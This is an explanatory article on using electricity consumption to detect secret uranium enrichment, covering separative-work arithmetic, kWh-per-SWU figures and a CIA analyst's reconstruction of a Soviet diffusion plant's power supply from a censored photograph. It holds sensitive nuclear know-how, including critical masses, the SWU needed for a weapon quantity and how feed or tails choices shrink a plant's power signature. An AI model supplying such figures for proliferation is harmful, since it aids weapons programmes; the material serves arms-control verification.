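# Electricity consumption as evidence of secret uranium enrichment

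## Why enriching uranium takes electricity

Uranium enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235, above the 0.7% found in nature. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and a nuclear weapon usually takes about 90%. A country that wants to build a uranium bomb in secret therefore has to hide an enrichment plant. The processes that countries have used on a large scale all run on electricity, so intelligence analysts have tried to estimate how much enriched uranium a suspect site could make from how much power it draws. The United States reasoned this way about the Soviet Union's early enrichment plants. The same idea could apply to agreements on artificial intelligence, since training a large AI model also takes a great deal of electricity.

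### The two isotopes

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. An atom of uranium-235 has 92 protons and 143 neutrons, and an atom of uranium-238 has three more neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, uranium-235 is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, in which one atom splits and releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so uranium that contains too much of it cannot keep the reaction going.

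Enrichment matters for a weapon because it lowers the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction. Boyer (2014), *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium as about 3,660 kg at 10% uranium-235, about 746 kg at 20%, about 137 kg at 50% and about 58 kg at 90%. At 5%, no practical amount is enough. Pure uranium-235 would lower the critical mass only to 47.5 kg, which is why weapon designers usually stop near 90%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is usually defined as starting at 20%, and exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?* also gives 20% as the minimum for a nuclear explosive and more than 90% as the ideal.

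A weapon can use much less than the bare critical mass, because its designers compress the metal and surround it with material that reflects neutrons back in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as its benchmark, equivalent to 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Many calculations, including the worked example below, instead use 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium.

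### Cascades, barriers and rotors

Uranium's isotopes are very hard to separate chemically because they behave alike in nearly every reaction. The two processes that industry has used on a large scale instead rely on the isotopes' difference in mass. Both start by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A molecule containing uranium-235 has a mass of 349 atomic mass units and one containing uranium-238 has a mass of 352, a difference of less than 1%.

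One pass through any enrichment device changes the mixture only slightly, so plants link many devices into a cascade. Each stage splits its gas into a slightly richer stream, which goes to the stage above, and a slightly poorer one, which returns to the stage below. Natural uranium enters part of the way along. The product comes out at the top, and the tails, uranium with some of its uranium-235 removed, come out at the bottom. The stages near the feed point are the largest because they handle the most gas. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, used an official's public remarks to work out a plausible layout for a 164-machine Iranian cascade, in which the feed enters a stage of 24 machines and the top stage has a single machine.

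Gaseous diffusion pumps the gas through porous barriers. Lighter molecules move slightly faster on average and so pass through the pores slightly more often. One stage can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most about 1.0043, the square root of the mass ratio 352/349. Going from natural uranium to 90% would therefore take more than 1,600 perfect stages, and real plants need many more. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the industry's trade body, a plant needs some 1,400 stages just to reach 3 to 4%. Each stage has a compressor, a diffuser that holds the barrier, and a heat exchanger. The gas loses pressure in crossing the barrier, so the next compressor has to squeeze it again. Squeezing heats the gas, and the plant has to remove that heat. Nearly all the electricity goes into this repeated compression. Mahrenholz and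 Quasebarth (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment*, a paper of the US Congressional Budget Office, put electricity at roughly 85% of the cost of diffusion.

The gas centrifuge spins the same gas inside a tall, thin cylinder called the rotor. The wall of a modern rotor moves at 400 to 500 metres per second or more, and the heavier molecules concentrate near it. A temperature difference along the rotor makes the gas circulate slowly, which carries the lighter and heavier fractions to opposite ends, where scoops draw them off. An electric motor at the base turns the rotor. The rotor spins in an evacuated casing with almost no friction, so once it is up to speed the motor only has to make up small losses. Each machine handles very little gas, so a plant runs many side by side in every stage, but each stage separates far more than a diffusion stage does. Glaser's model of an early Pakistani type gives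 a separation factor of 1.26 to 1.48, depending on how fast gas flows through the machine. The World Nuclear Association says a centrifuge cascade has 10 to 20 stages, while a diffusion plant needs a thousand or more.

Some other enrichment methods use even more electricity than diffusion. The electromagnetic process, which the United States used in the Second World War, bends beams of uranium ions in a magnetic field. It uses about ten times as much energy as diffusion, according to the World Nuclear Association. South Africa's vortex-tube plant of the early 1980s used about 10,000 kilowatt-hours to do the same amount of enrichment work as a diffusion plant does with about 2,500.

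### Separative work

The work needed to produce a kilogram of enriched uranium depends on how enriched the product is, how enriched the starting material was and how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. The standard measure of this work is the separative work unit (SWU), stated in kilograms. It is not a unit of energy, although the energy a plant uses is closely tied to the amount of separative work it does.

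The calculation starts with a balance of masses. Write F, P and W for the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and e_F, e_P and e_W for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears on the way, and no uranium-235 either, so:

F = P + W

F × e_F = P × e_P + W × e_W

The second ingredient is the value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(e) = (2e − 1) × ln[e / (1 − e)]

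V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets closer to pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Separative work is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

separative work = P × V(e_P) + W × V(e_W) − F × V(e_F)

V has its odd shape because, as Glaser explains, the separative power of a machine should not depend on the material passing through it. A centrifuge should count for the same number of SWU per year whether the gas inside is natural or already half enriched, and only a function with the right curvature makes this true. A centrifuge also draws about the same power whatever the enrichment of its gas. In a diffusion plant, both power and separative work rise with the amount of gas the compressors move. Both kinds of plant therefore use a roughly fixed number of kilowatt-hours per SWU, which makes electricity consumption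 useful as evidence.

Now take 25 kg of 90% uranium, made from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) in a plant that leaves 0.32% in its tails. The mass balance gives the feed:

F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.0032) / (0.00711 − 0.0032) ≈ 5,734 kg

The tails are the rest, about 5,709 kg. The values are V(0.90) ≈ 1.758, V(0.0032) ≈ 5.705 and V(0.00711) ≈ 4.869, so:

separative work = 25 × 1.758 + 5,709 × 5.705 − 5,734 × 4.869 ≈ 4,700 SWU

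That is 188 SWU per kilogram, or roughly 190, so 25 kg takes about 4,750 SWU. Boyer's rule of thumb is about 5,000 SWU for the IAEA's slightly larger quantity.

A plant that leaves more uranium-235 in its tails does less work on each kilogram of feed but needs more feed. With tails of 0.20%, the formula gives about 227 SWU and 176 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of product. Boyer's numbers work out at 193 SWU with tails of 0.30%, and Glaser gives 165 SWU and 280 kg of feed with tails of 0.40%. An outsider who knows a plant's separative work exactly but not its tails could therefore be wrong by more than a third about how much weapons uranium it made. The operator can choose its tails to save either uranium or electricity, and a country with plenty of ore and little power would choose high tails.

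Most of the separative work is done at low enrichment. By Boyer's reckoning, enriching natural uranium to 3.5% takes 63% of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to just under 20% takes about nine-tenths. This is because the plant has to process much more material at the start, more than five tonnes in the example above, compared with only some tens of kilograms at the end. A secret plant that starts from reactor-grade uranium at 3.5% would need about 2,000 SWU to produce the IAEA's quantity, compared with 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, so it would use a little over a third as much electricity.

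The total also doesn't show what the plant made. Producing a kilogram of 5% uranium with tails of 0.25% takes 7.9 SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. The 4,750 SWU that yield 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium could therefore instead yield about 600 kg of reactor fuel, using the same amount of electricity.

### Electricity per unit of work

Energy intensity, the electricity a plant uses for each SWU, connects the two halves of the estimate. The World Nuclear Association gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU for gaseous diffusion in one place and 2,400 in another, and 40 to 50 for modern centrifuges.

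Operators' and governments' figures for real plants allow a rough check. At Tricastin in southern France a diffusion plant, Georges Besse I, ran until 2012 with a capacity of 10.8 million SWU per year. Its centrifuge successor, Georges Besse II, has a capacity of 7.5 million. The company that runs the site, Orano, puts the old process at 2,500 megawatts (MW) and the new one at 50 MW, and adds that the new plant needs no cooling water from the Rhône. France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN (2017), gives 3,000 MW and 75 MW for the same pair. For the three American diffusion plants Mahrenholz and Quasebarth give about 6,000 MW, and an annual capacity of 27.3 million SWU. At the other end of the scale, Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, takes 200 watts and 5 SWU per year for a single P-2, an early Pakistani centrifuge that descends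 from a German design. Dividing a year's electricity by a year's separative work, on the assumption that each plant ran at full capacity all year, gives these intensities:

| Plant or machine | Process | kWh per SWU | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical diffusion plant | Diffusion | 2,400–2,500 | World Nuclear Association |
| Georges Besse I | Diffusion | about 2,000 or 2,400 | Arithmetic from Orano or ASN |
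| Three US plants, 1983 | Diffusion | about 1,900 | Arithmetic from Mahrenholz and Quasebarth |
| Typical modern plant | Centrifuge | 40–50 | World Nuclear Association |
| Georges Besse II | Centrifuge | about 58 or 88 | Arithmetic from Orano or ASN |
| P-2 machine | Centrifuge | about 350 | Arithmetic from Habib |

The diffusion figures agree to within about a quarter, which is decent for round numbers. The two French figures for the same centrifuge plant differ by half, perhaps because one is an average and the other a peak, or because one includes support buildings. Published figures for a plant's "consumption" can be imprecise even when nobody is hiding anything. "100 kWh per SWU or less" is a safe summary for a modern centrifuge plant, but not for a country's first machines. The P-2 figure is several times higher, though still far below the diffusion figures, and it rests on a single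 power rating that Habib took from the open literature.

These intensities made diffusion plants very conspicuous. The World Nuclear Association repeats an unattributed estimate that enrichment accounted for 7% of US electricity demand at the height of the Cold War. Georges Besse I used most of the output of the four-reactor nuclear power station beside it.

An analyst looking at a suspected plant runs the calculation backwards:

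separative work (SWU) = load (kW) × hours of operation / energy intensity (kWh per SWU)

A diffusion plant that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, that is about 350,000 SWU. At 190 SWU per kilogram, it is enough for roughly 1,840 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or more than seventy lots of 25 kg. US analysts followed this pattern in their estimates of particular Soviet plants, with many more complications.

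Each number in the formula can be wrong for a different reason. The load must cover only the enrichment process, not a factory or town on the same power line. The hours are the easiest to estimate for a centrifuge plant, since operators keep centrifuges spinning for years and cannot simply stop and restart them as demand changes. The energy intensity depends on the enrichment technology. If the 100 MW went to modern centrifuges at 50 kWh per SWU, they would produce about 17.5 million SWU in a year, which is fifty times what a diffusion plant would produce with the same power and more than twice the capacity of Georges Besse II. Producing the 4,750 SWU for 25 kg of weapons uranium over a year would take a steady 1.4 MW in a diffusion plant, or about 11.9 million kWh in total, and about 27 kW in a modern centrifuge plant.

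## How a CIA analyst measured a Soviet plant's power supply from a magazine photograph

To calculate a plant's enriched uranium output from its electricity use, an analyst must first know its load, which the Soviet Union did not publish for its secret plants. In 1958 and 1959 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, estimated the load of the gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk in the Urals. Working mainly from a censored photograph in a popular magazine, he arrived at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. After an American spy plane photographed the plant in July 1959, the CIA judged that his estimate was about 10% too high.

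*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how Reeves made the estimate. Henry Lowenhaupt, a colleague in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division who had pushed Reeves into trying, wrote it as a secret article for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, and the CIA released it in 1994. It is therefore a participant's account of a success, written for colleagues about eight years after the event. A second declassified document, from 1961, supports some of the details, but Lowenhaupt had no Soviet figure for the load to compare with the estimate.

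### Three secret sites

Reeves's job was to collect data on the power stations and transmission lines around known or suspected Soviet atomic sites and work out how much electricity each site was using. Lowenhaupt treats a site's output as directly proportional to its power consumption. That works for a diffusion plant but is much less reliable for a plutonium reactor, where the electricity mostly drives the cooling pumps.

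Another branch of the CIA was working on the same problem by subtracting ordinary users' consumption from a whole region's generation. Its economists worked in kilowatt-hours, the total energy used over a period, because an ordinary factory's load varies. Reeves used megawatts, the flow at a given moment, which is good enough for a plant that runs steadily day and night. Agency managers doubted that either method, or both together, would ever produce a reliable figure.

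Three sites in the Urals mattered most. The CIA knew that Verkh-Neyvinsk, north of the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), had a diffusion plant, and that Kyshtym, to the south, was the main Soviet centre for making plutonium. A closed area farther north, near Nizhnyaya Tura, contained some kind of atomic complex that nobody had identified. The CIA named the sites after nearby towns. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* matches them to the closed cities of Novouralsk, Ozersk and Lesnoy.

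Soviet officials treated the generation, transmission and use of electricity in the Urals as secret. Censors reviewed every article on the subject, and Lowenhaupt thought they did this well. In the region, foreigners could travel only to and through Perm, Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk. For a serious description of the whole network, the CIA had to go back to two intelligence reports that the German general staff received in 1944.

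The secrecy around the plants was tighter still. The closed cities appeared on no maps and sat behind double fences, and censors read the residents' letters. Bukharin quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, asked to move the first plutonium plant to a lakeside site because steam from cooling towers, especially in winter, would have given the plant away. A diffusion plant's power supply could not be hidden in a similar way. The power had to arrive over high-voltage lines, crews had to clear strips of forest to put them up, and the engineers who built them belonged to an industry whose members wrote about their work in trade journals.

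### The board on the wall

In July 1958, issue 29 of the Soviet illustrated magazine *Ogonek*, roughly a counterpart of the American *Look*, printed a photograph of the office in Sverdlovsk that directed the flow of electricity through the Urals. A large board on the wall showed a diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. Reeves, who had run the Boston power system from the same kind of room, found the picture in August and teasingly remarked that the power feeds to the atomic sites were probably there in front of them.

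Lowenhaupt took the joke seriously and proposed that they read the board. Reeves thought it was hopeless. The Soviets had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped out part of the board. Reeves had never seen a Russian dispatching office, the symbols were unclear, and he knew nobody in America or Britain who could explain them. The two men argued on and off for days, and Lowenhaupt says he lost most of the arguments.

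The arguing did break the puzzle into separate questions. The two men did not know whether the board covered just the Sverdlovsk area or the whole of the Urals and the regions around it. They also did not know which lines the designers had drawn. If the board included only the main lines at 220 and 110 kilovolts (kV), each one was important, but if it went down to 35 or 10 kV, many were minor local feeders. They did not know which way was north either, or whether the layout followed geography at all.

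The symbols were harder to interpret. A power station's board might show only its switches, or its transformers and generators too. Electricity travels in three phases, so every line has three conductors and every switch is really three switches. If the designers had drawn all three, a simple count would be three times too high. Some boards had many kinds of symbols and others had few, which suggested that the complicated ones were power stations and the simple ones substations. If so, the dots on the side of a station's board away from the lines might be its turbogenerators, each a steam turbine with the generator it drives.

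Reeves could test that last guess. A British delegation of power engineers had toured two of the large stations in 1957 and counted five machines at the Mid-Urals station north of Sverdlovsk and eight at the South Urals station outside Chelyabinsk. He had very little on the other stations. One press reference mentioned the eleventh and twelfth boilers at Nizhnyaya Tura, but he had no way to work out the number of generators from the number of boilers. Other sources briefly mentioned "6 or 7" turbines at Verkhniy Tagil and at least five at Serov. He knew little more than the names of dozens of smaller plants.

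### Kama, and what followed from it

Reeves started with the long board at the lower left of the picture, which he recognised as showing the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. Kama was unusual in having 24 small generators, but, as Lowenhaupt pointed out, a meter in the foreground hid that part of the board. The censor had covered the station's name but not the lines running from it, and Reeves recognised their pattern from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal.

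From Kama he could follow the lines. The Soviets had published that they built two 220 kV lines between 1955 and 1957 from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. Another 220 kV line reached the same substation from the east, running from the South Urals station through Shagol, a substation in Chelyabinsk, and past Kamensk. So the large upright board in the middle of the picture, where these lines met, was South Substation. The big horizontal board at the far right was the South Urals station, and the boards on the way to it were Kamensk and Shagol.

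If that was right, the South Urals board should have eight generator dots, and it did. A diagram on the back cover of the June 1957 issue of *Teploenergetika*, a Soviet power engineering journal, gave the same number as the British visitors had. A board to the left of South Substation had five dots, which fitted the Mid-Urals station. Reeves could now tell that the whole board covered all of the Urals and some adjoining regions, that it generally included only the 220 and 110 kV lines, and that it ran roughly with east at the top and south to the right.

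He kept using generator counts this way as he identified more stations. The table compares the picture with the evidence that he or the British had from other sources.

| Power station | Generators in the picture | Evidence from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kama | Hidden behind a meter | 24 known; Reeves recognised the line connections |
| South Urals | 8 | 8, from the British delegation and a Soviet journal |
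| Mid-Urals | 5 | 5, from the British delegation |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | 9 | A mention of "turbogenerator No. 9" in a Soviet book |
| Verkhniy Tagil | 5 | "6 or 7" in the press |
| Argayash | 7 | None; Reeves knew only that it reached full capacity in 1957 |

The match at the South Urals station is the most convincing of these, because Reeves had identified the station from the lines on the board before he counted the dots. He took the mismatch at Verkhniy Tagil to mean that the photograph was taken before the later machines started up, which let him date it to between the middle of 1957 and July 1958.

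### The missing pieces

Reeves needed three more months to be sure he understood the picture and another two to work out what followed from it. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt suspects the true number was higher and that Reeves remembered only the items that had mattered.

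Reeves was partly lucky. In a 1948 issue of a Soviet journal on power stations, he found a short report of a three-day conference in Moscow that set out a plan for expanding the Urals network. He assumed the plan was a blueprint for supplying the atomic plants, which could have badly misled him but turned out to be correct. Late in 1958 the Soviets published a book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals, with an authoritative diagram of the network as it stood in 1945. Reeves also found another copy of the *Ogonek* picture, trimmed slightly higher up. The extra strip let him infer a 220 kV substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk that the first copy had given no sign of.

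Some of the remaining evidence came from camera balloons, whose photographs showed power lines as strips through the forest. The balloons were probably part of the Genetrix programme. Lowenhaupt explained in *Mission to Birch Woods* that in this programme the United States let unmanned camera balloons drift across the Soviet Union. Americans were still recovering balloons while Reeves was at work, including one from the water near Iceland.

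Reeves could place the three atomic sites on the board fairly easily, because they had large substations and no city nearby that needed one. Tracing the lines to them was much harder. The left edge of the picture cut off the section between Kama and Nizhnyaya Tura, so he could not count along it from one known substation to the next. The top edge cut off the lines leaving the Nizhnyaya Tura station, the main source of power in the north. The Soviet technical press had reported two 220 kV lines from there "to Sverdlovsk", but the board showed only one line reaching South Substation from that direction.

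Reeves plotted every prisoner's report and every ground photograph of a power line around Sverdlovsk on a large map. Most of this material came from requests he had sent out two years earlier. He still could not locate South Substation to within 20 miles, and no attaché or former prisoner had reported a 220 kV line running north to south through the city. So he had to consider whether "South Substation" was a cover name for the substation at the diffusion plant, which was to the north. The two lines from Kama, which could generate about 500 MW, ended at South Substation, so if he had wrongly accepted the cover name, he might have credited all of that power to the plant.

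On a balloon photograph, he found the strip of the Kama lines west of Sverdlovsk, far south of where he had expected it, which placed South Substation well south of the city. Another photograph showed that no 220 kV line ran from South Substation to the town of Polevskoy. From the width of the strip through the trees, he judged that two 110 kV lines probably did.

Reeves used the anniversary book to explain the second line from the north. He read in it that the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura was 102 miles long and had gone into service in August 1951. He measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. He then measured several other lines and could account for all the press figures on how many miles of line the Soviets had built in each quarter or year. He concluded that two lines ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to the diffusion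 plant and that only one continued to South Substation.

A later source supports the arithmetic. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), a top-secret National Photographic Interpretation Center survey that the US government has since declassified, gives coordinates for all three places. The straight-line distance from the Nizhnyaya Tura station is about 94 miles to Verkh-Neyvinsk and about 133 miles to South Substation, so a 102-mile line could have reached Verkh-Neyvinsk but not South Substation.

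This was the most important step in the estimate, because if both lines had gone to Sverdlovsk, as the press reports implied, most of the Nizhnyaya Tura station's output would have gone to cities and factories. Photographs from the balloon from Iceland strengthened the case by showing that the 220 kV route bypassed Nizhniy Tagil, the big industrial town in between. Reeves took this to mean that the station existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

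### Why he counted lines and stations

All of a plant's power passes through its substations, but whether Reeves could use them to measure the supply depended on what the dots on the substation boards meant. If the dots were transformers, counting them would have been enough to estimate the power flowing through a large substation within narrow limits, because a transformer has a rated capacity. If they were switches, a count gave only the number of circuits, because a switch on a 220 kV line looks the same on a diagram whether the line is carrying 20 MW or 150 MW.

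Reeves decided that the dots nearest the lines were switches, which left him to work from the lines and the stations, using what Lowenhaupt calls network theory. A network stores almost no electricity, so at any moment the flow into each junction equals the flow out of it. An analyst who knows how much the stations generate, which lines leave them and how much the other users along those lines consume can calculate how much reaches the plant. Voltage also matters, since a 220 kV line can carry two to four times as much power as a 110 kV line of the same length. For Verkh-Neyvinsk, Reeves arrived at three 220 kV lines and seven 110 kV lines.

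Lowenhaupt gives the result of the calculation without the working. The station capacities in the 1961 survey are later than Reeves's picture, and the network was growing fast, but they give a rough idea of how the supply was divided. The National Photographic Interpretation Center put the Nizhnyaya Tura station at about 550 MW. If it supplied only the two atomic sites, and the nearer site took up to 100 MW, then at full output it would have had 450 to 550 MW left for Verkh-Neyvinsk. The other half of a 1,000 MW load would have had to come over the remaining lines. The Center listed the 234 MW Mid-Urals station as supplying both Sverdlovsk and the diffusion plant at 110 kV. The nearby Verkhniy Tagil station had about 800 MW by the time of the survey.

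Misjudging a small town on one of the lines shifts the answer by only a few megawatts, but a wrong guess about where a 220 kV line ends can shift it by hundreds, so Reeves spent most of his eight months on the map.

### The estimates and the U-2

Reeves gave his figures in April 1959. The CIA report *Availability of Electric Power to Soviet Atomic Energy Installations in the Urals* followed on 4 June, and the photo-interpreters listed it among their sources two years later. In July 1959 a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, flew over the Urals. A U-2 had already photographed a Siberian enrichment plant near Tomsk in 1957. According to Gresham, a writer of popular military history, the Urals flight took place on 9 July with Marty Knutson as pilot, and Lowenhaupt's team had used Reeves's work to help choose the targets.

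| Site | Reeves's estimate | Range | What the U-2 photographs added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verkh-Neyvinsk (diffusion plant) | 1,000 MW ± 15% | 850–1,150 MW | Estimate about 10% high, which implies roughly 910 MW |
| Kyshtym (plutonium) | 150 MW ± 30% | 105–195 MW | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura (unidentified) | Up to 100 MW | Not given | Substations as Reeves expected |

The estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk was about half of the roughly 2,000 MW that Lowenhaupt says the American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew. The margin of error for Verkh-Neyvinsk, plus or minus 150 MW, was as large as the whole estimate for Kyshtym.

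The photographs confirmed much of the reasoning as well as the total. The substations at Verkh-Neyvinsk were much as Reeves had deduced, apart from one that had been cropped out of the magazine picture, and the dots were switches. The interpreters could also see two 220 kV lines between Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, which the National Photographic Interpretation Center still listed in 1961. They saw no connection between these lines and the large substation at Nizhniy Tagil, but haze kept them from ruling one out. The Center counted seven substations at Verkh-Neyvinsk, six of which served the plant.

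The "10 percent high" figure compares one CIA estimate with a second, better-informed one. Aerial photographs show lines, transformers and buildings, and interpreters had to estimate the flow of electricity from those. Lowenhaupt gives no margin of error for the second estimate, and the interpreters weren't working blind, since the agency already had Reeves's number. I would still take the check seriously, because it would have exposed a large mistake, such as a missing pair of lines, and large mistakes are the most dangerous in this kind of work.

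That flight provided no comparable test of Reeves's other two figures. Kyshtym was under cloud, and in 1961 the photo-interpreters still listed it among the cloud-covered areas that needed more study. The Kyshtym estimate rests on the network alone, mainly on the identification of the Argayash station, which supplied most of the site's electricity and steam.

The electricity supply at Nizhnyaya Tura did not show what the site was for. Lowenhaupt writes that the Soviets turned out to be making and storing nuclear weapons there. Bukharin lists it as a producer of highly enriched uranium until the late 1950s and as a warhead assembly plant only after that, and he adds that Washington knew of the site in 1959 but learned what it did later. Whether a site enriches uranium or assembles warheads matters a great deal to anyone counting bombs. A load of up to 100 MW is big enough for a substantial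 enrichment plant, but on the board it looked the same as a load unrelated to enrichment.

The 1,000 MW figure also covered only the period around the photograph. A stock of uranium builds up over years, and the Soviets had been adding lines and generators, so the CIA needed to know how much power the plant had drawn in each year since it started. Reeves and the economic analysts spent another year going through that history from 1947 to 1957, reference by reference.

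## Aerial photographs and regional power balances

Reeves worked out the load at Verkh-Neyvinsk from the lines and stations that fed it. The CIA had two other ways to estimate a secret plant's load. Its analysts could study overhead photographs of the plant, or its economists could add up a region's generation, subtract what ordinary users consumed and attribute the rest to the atomic sites. Photographs show how much power a site could draw, which can be well above its actual use. Subtraction estimates actual use, but the result is a small difference between large, uncertain numbers.

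### How the CIA found the Tomsk plant

Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial photographs since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. That year he persuaded an Air Force colleague to propose flying a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, refused permission. By 1957 the United States had the U-2, and the CIA asked Lowenhaupt to prepare the atomic targets for its flights over central Asia and Siberia.

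U-2 planners had to know where to send the aircraft, because its best photographs, taken straight down, covered a band only five miles wide. Tomsk, in central Siberia, was at the limit of the U-2's range, so the pilot could not spend time searching. The Soviet Union had closed the city to foreigners in January 1952. Western attachés photographed other cities from the Trans-Siberian Railway, but the line did not pass close enough to Tomsk.

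The evidence of atomic activity there consisted of a hat and reports from three returned Germans. A blacksmith had heard local people joke that "Atomsk" would be a better name for the town. A second man described an enterprise known as the Post Box, but his interrogator noted that he had a very poor memory and possibly a mental disorder. The third, a former prisoner of war, had worked as a tailor about twelve kilometres north of the city in 1949. He reported that some 12,000 convicts had passed through the baths of a nearby penal camp within eight days that spring and had then gone to work in a fenced area by the village of Iglakovo. He fitted uniforms for the officers in charge, and his supervisor told him that the fenced area was to be an atomic energy plant.

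The tailor could give a location but not the type of plant. The evidence for the type came from the fur hat, which CIA officer John Craig obtained in the summer of 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Government laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium, slightly enriched in uranium-235, on the outside of the hat. They found no plutonium and no uranium-236, and the absence of uranium-236 ruled out fallout and uranium that had been through a reactor. Lowenhaupt considered whether a factory for warhead parts could have left the same trace, decided the site was too big for that, and marked it as an enrichment plant. He centred the target on the spot where the tailor had seen the convicts go.

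### What the U-2 photographed

The U-2 crossed Tomsk in clear weather on 21 August 1957, and its photographs confirmed the tailor's account. They showed a complex of about 40 square miles on the bank of the Tom river. A thermal power station stood at the western edge. The interpreters put its capacity at 400 MW, and builders were still extending it. The site could also draw power from a station in Tomsk and from the grid of the Kuznetsk coal basin. Four working diffusion buildings and a fifth under construction stood east of the power station. Lowenhaupt puts the diffusion plant at about one-sixth the size of the one at Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 MW.

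If power rises in proportion to size, a plant one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge would need about 330 MW. A 400 MW station could supply that, but neither number is a measurement of the plant's load. The station also had to supply a new town, workshops and plutonium reactors, though grid connections let the site draw more power than the station produced.

A diffusion plant's size is a rough guide to its power use because plants differ in how much power they use per square metre. Zhang and von Hippel collected figures for the buildings and power use of several plants in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (2000). The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, typically drew about 1,000 MW, or 2.6 kilowatts per square metre of its process buildings. At full capacity it would have drawn 2,260 MW, or about 6 kilowatts per square metre. The Oak Ridge buildings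 covered about 42 hectares, and one-sixth of that area, 7 hectares, would draw between 180 and 420 MW at the two Portsmouth rates. An analyst who knows only the roof area therefore can't estimate a plant's power use to much better than a factor of two.

The size of a power station's buildings suggests its capacity, and new foundations show that it is being expanded. Substations and the strips cleared for power lines show where the power goes. Cooling towers show roughly how much heat a plant was built to shed. These features indicate only capacity, and even that was hard to estimate. Lowenhaupt had expected the photographs to be easy to interpret, but they took months, because Soviet engineers had designed their atomic plants from scratch and the buildings did not look like American ones. The first report from the Tomsk flight described two reactors, one nearly finished, when in fact one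 was already running and two more were under construction.

The photographs also could not show when each building had started operating. The CIA got most of those dates in the spring of 1958 from a defector who had served in a construction brigade at the site.

### Subtracting the known users

The economists' power balance did not depend on finding the plant first. In its simplest form it is:

hidden use = generation + imports − exports − losses − known uses

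The trouble is that the hidden use is what remains after several much larger quantities have cancelled out, while their errors do not cancel.

In 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center estimated that power stations in the Urals had a capacity of 6,500 MW. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose they ran at 70% of that capacity on average, which would give about 40 billion kWh a year. Suppose also, for now, that no power crossed the region's borders.

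| Item | Billion kWh | Assumed error | Error in billion kWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 40 | ±5% | ±2.0 |
| Line losses and the stations' own use | 4 | ±25% | ±1.0 |
| Ordinary industry, railways and towns | 27 | ±10% | ±2.7 |
| Remainder | 9 | ±39% | ±3.5 |

If the three errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(2.0² + 1.0² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.5 billion kWh. The remainder of 9 billion kWh equals a steady load of about 1,030 MW, so with this error the true load could be anywhere from about 630 to 1,430 MW. If all three errors shifted the remainder in the same direction, the range would be about 380 to 1,680 MW. To reach the 15% margin that Reeves claimed for Verkh-Neyvinsk, the economists would have had to know generation to within about 2%, ordinary consumption to within 4% and losses to within 10%.

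A smaller plant would be undetectable in the power balance. A diffusion plant with a steady load of 100 MW uses about 0.9 billion kWh a year, a quarter of the error in the table, but in that year it could make roughly seventy 25 kg lots of weapons-grade uranium.

Imports make the problem worse, because the 6,500 MW figure excluded any power the Urals received over a new high-voltage line from the Volga hydroelectric station near Kuybyshev. If that line supplied a steady 300 MW and the economists missed it, they would estimate the remainder in the example at 9 billion kWh when it was actually about 11.6 billion.

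The real inputs look shaky, though their quality is hard to judge. The CIA's *Table Showing USSR Electric Power Development by Economic Regions* (1953) draws on Soviet newspapers and books published between 1934 and August 1951. For a later set of estimates, of capacity at individual stations through 1965, the CIA relied largely on published Soviet plans and on how much power it thought particular local factories would need. Where it had no published regional total, it used fragments of information and planned output. The agency kept making such estimates for years, and its *USSR* (1975) gives an estimated capacity for every known Soviet station of 24 MW and over.

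Estimating a power station's capacity from the needs of the factory beside it is a particular problem in a power balance, because the analyst then subtracts that factory's consumption from the station's output. The same guess affects both figures. If it is too high, the two errors partly cancel. But if the station also supplies a secret plant, the capacity estimate will be too low by roughly the amount of power that plant uses, which is what the analyst is trying to find.

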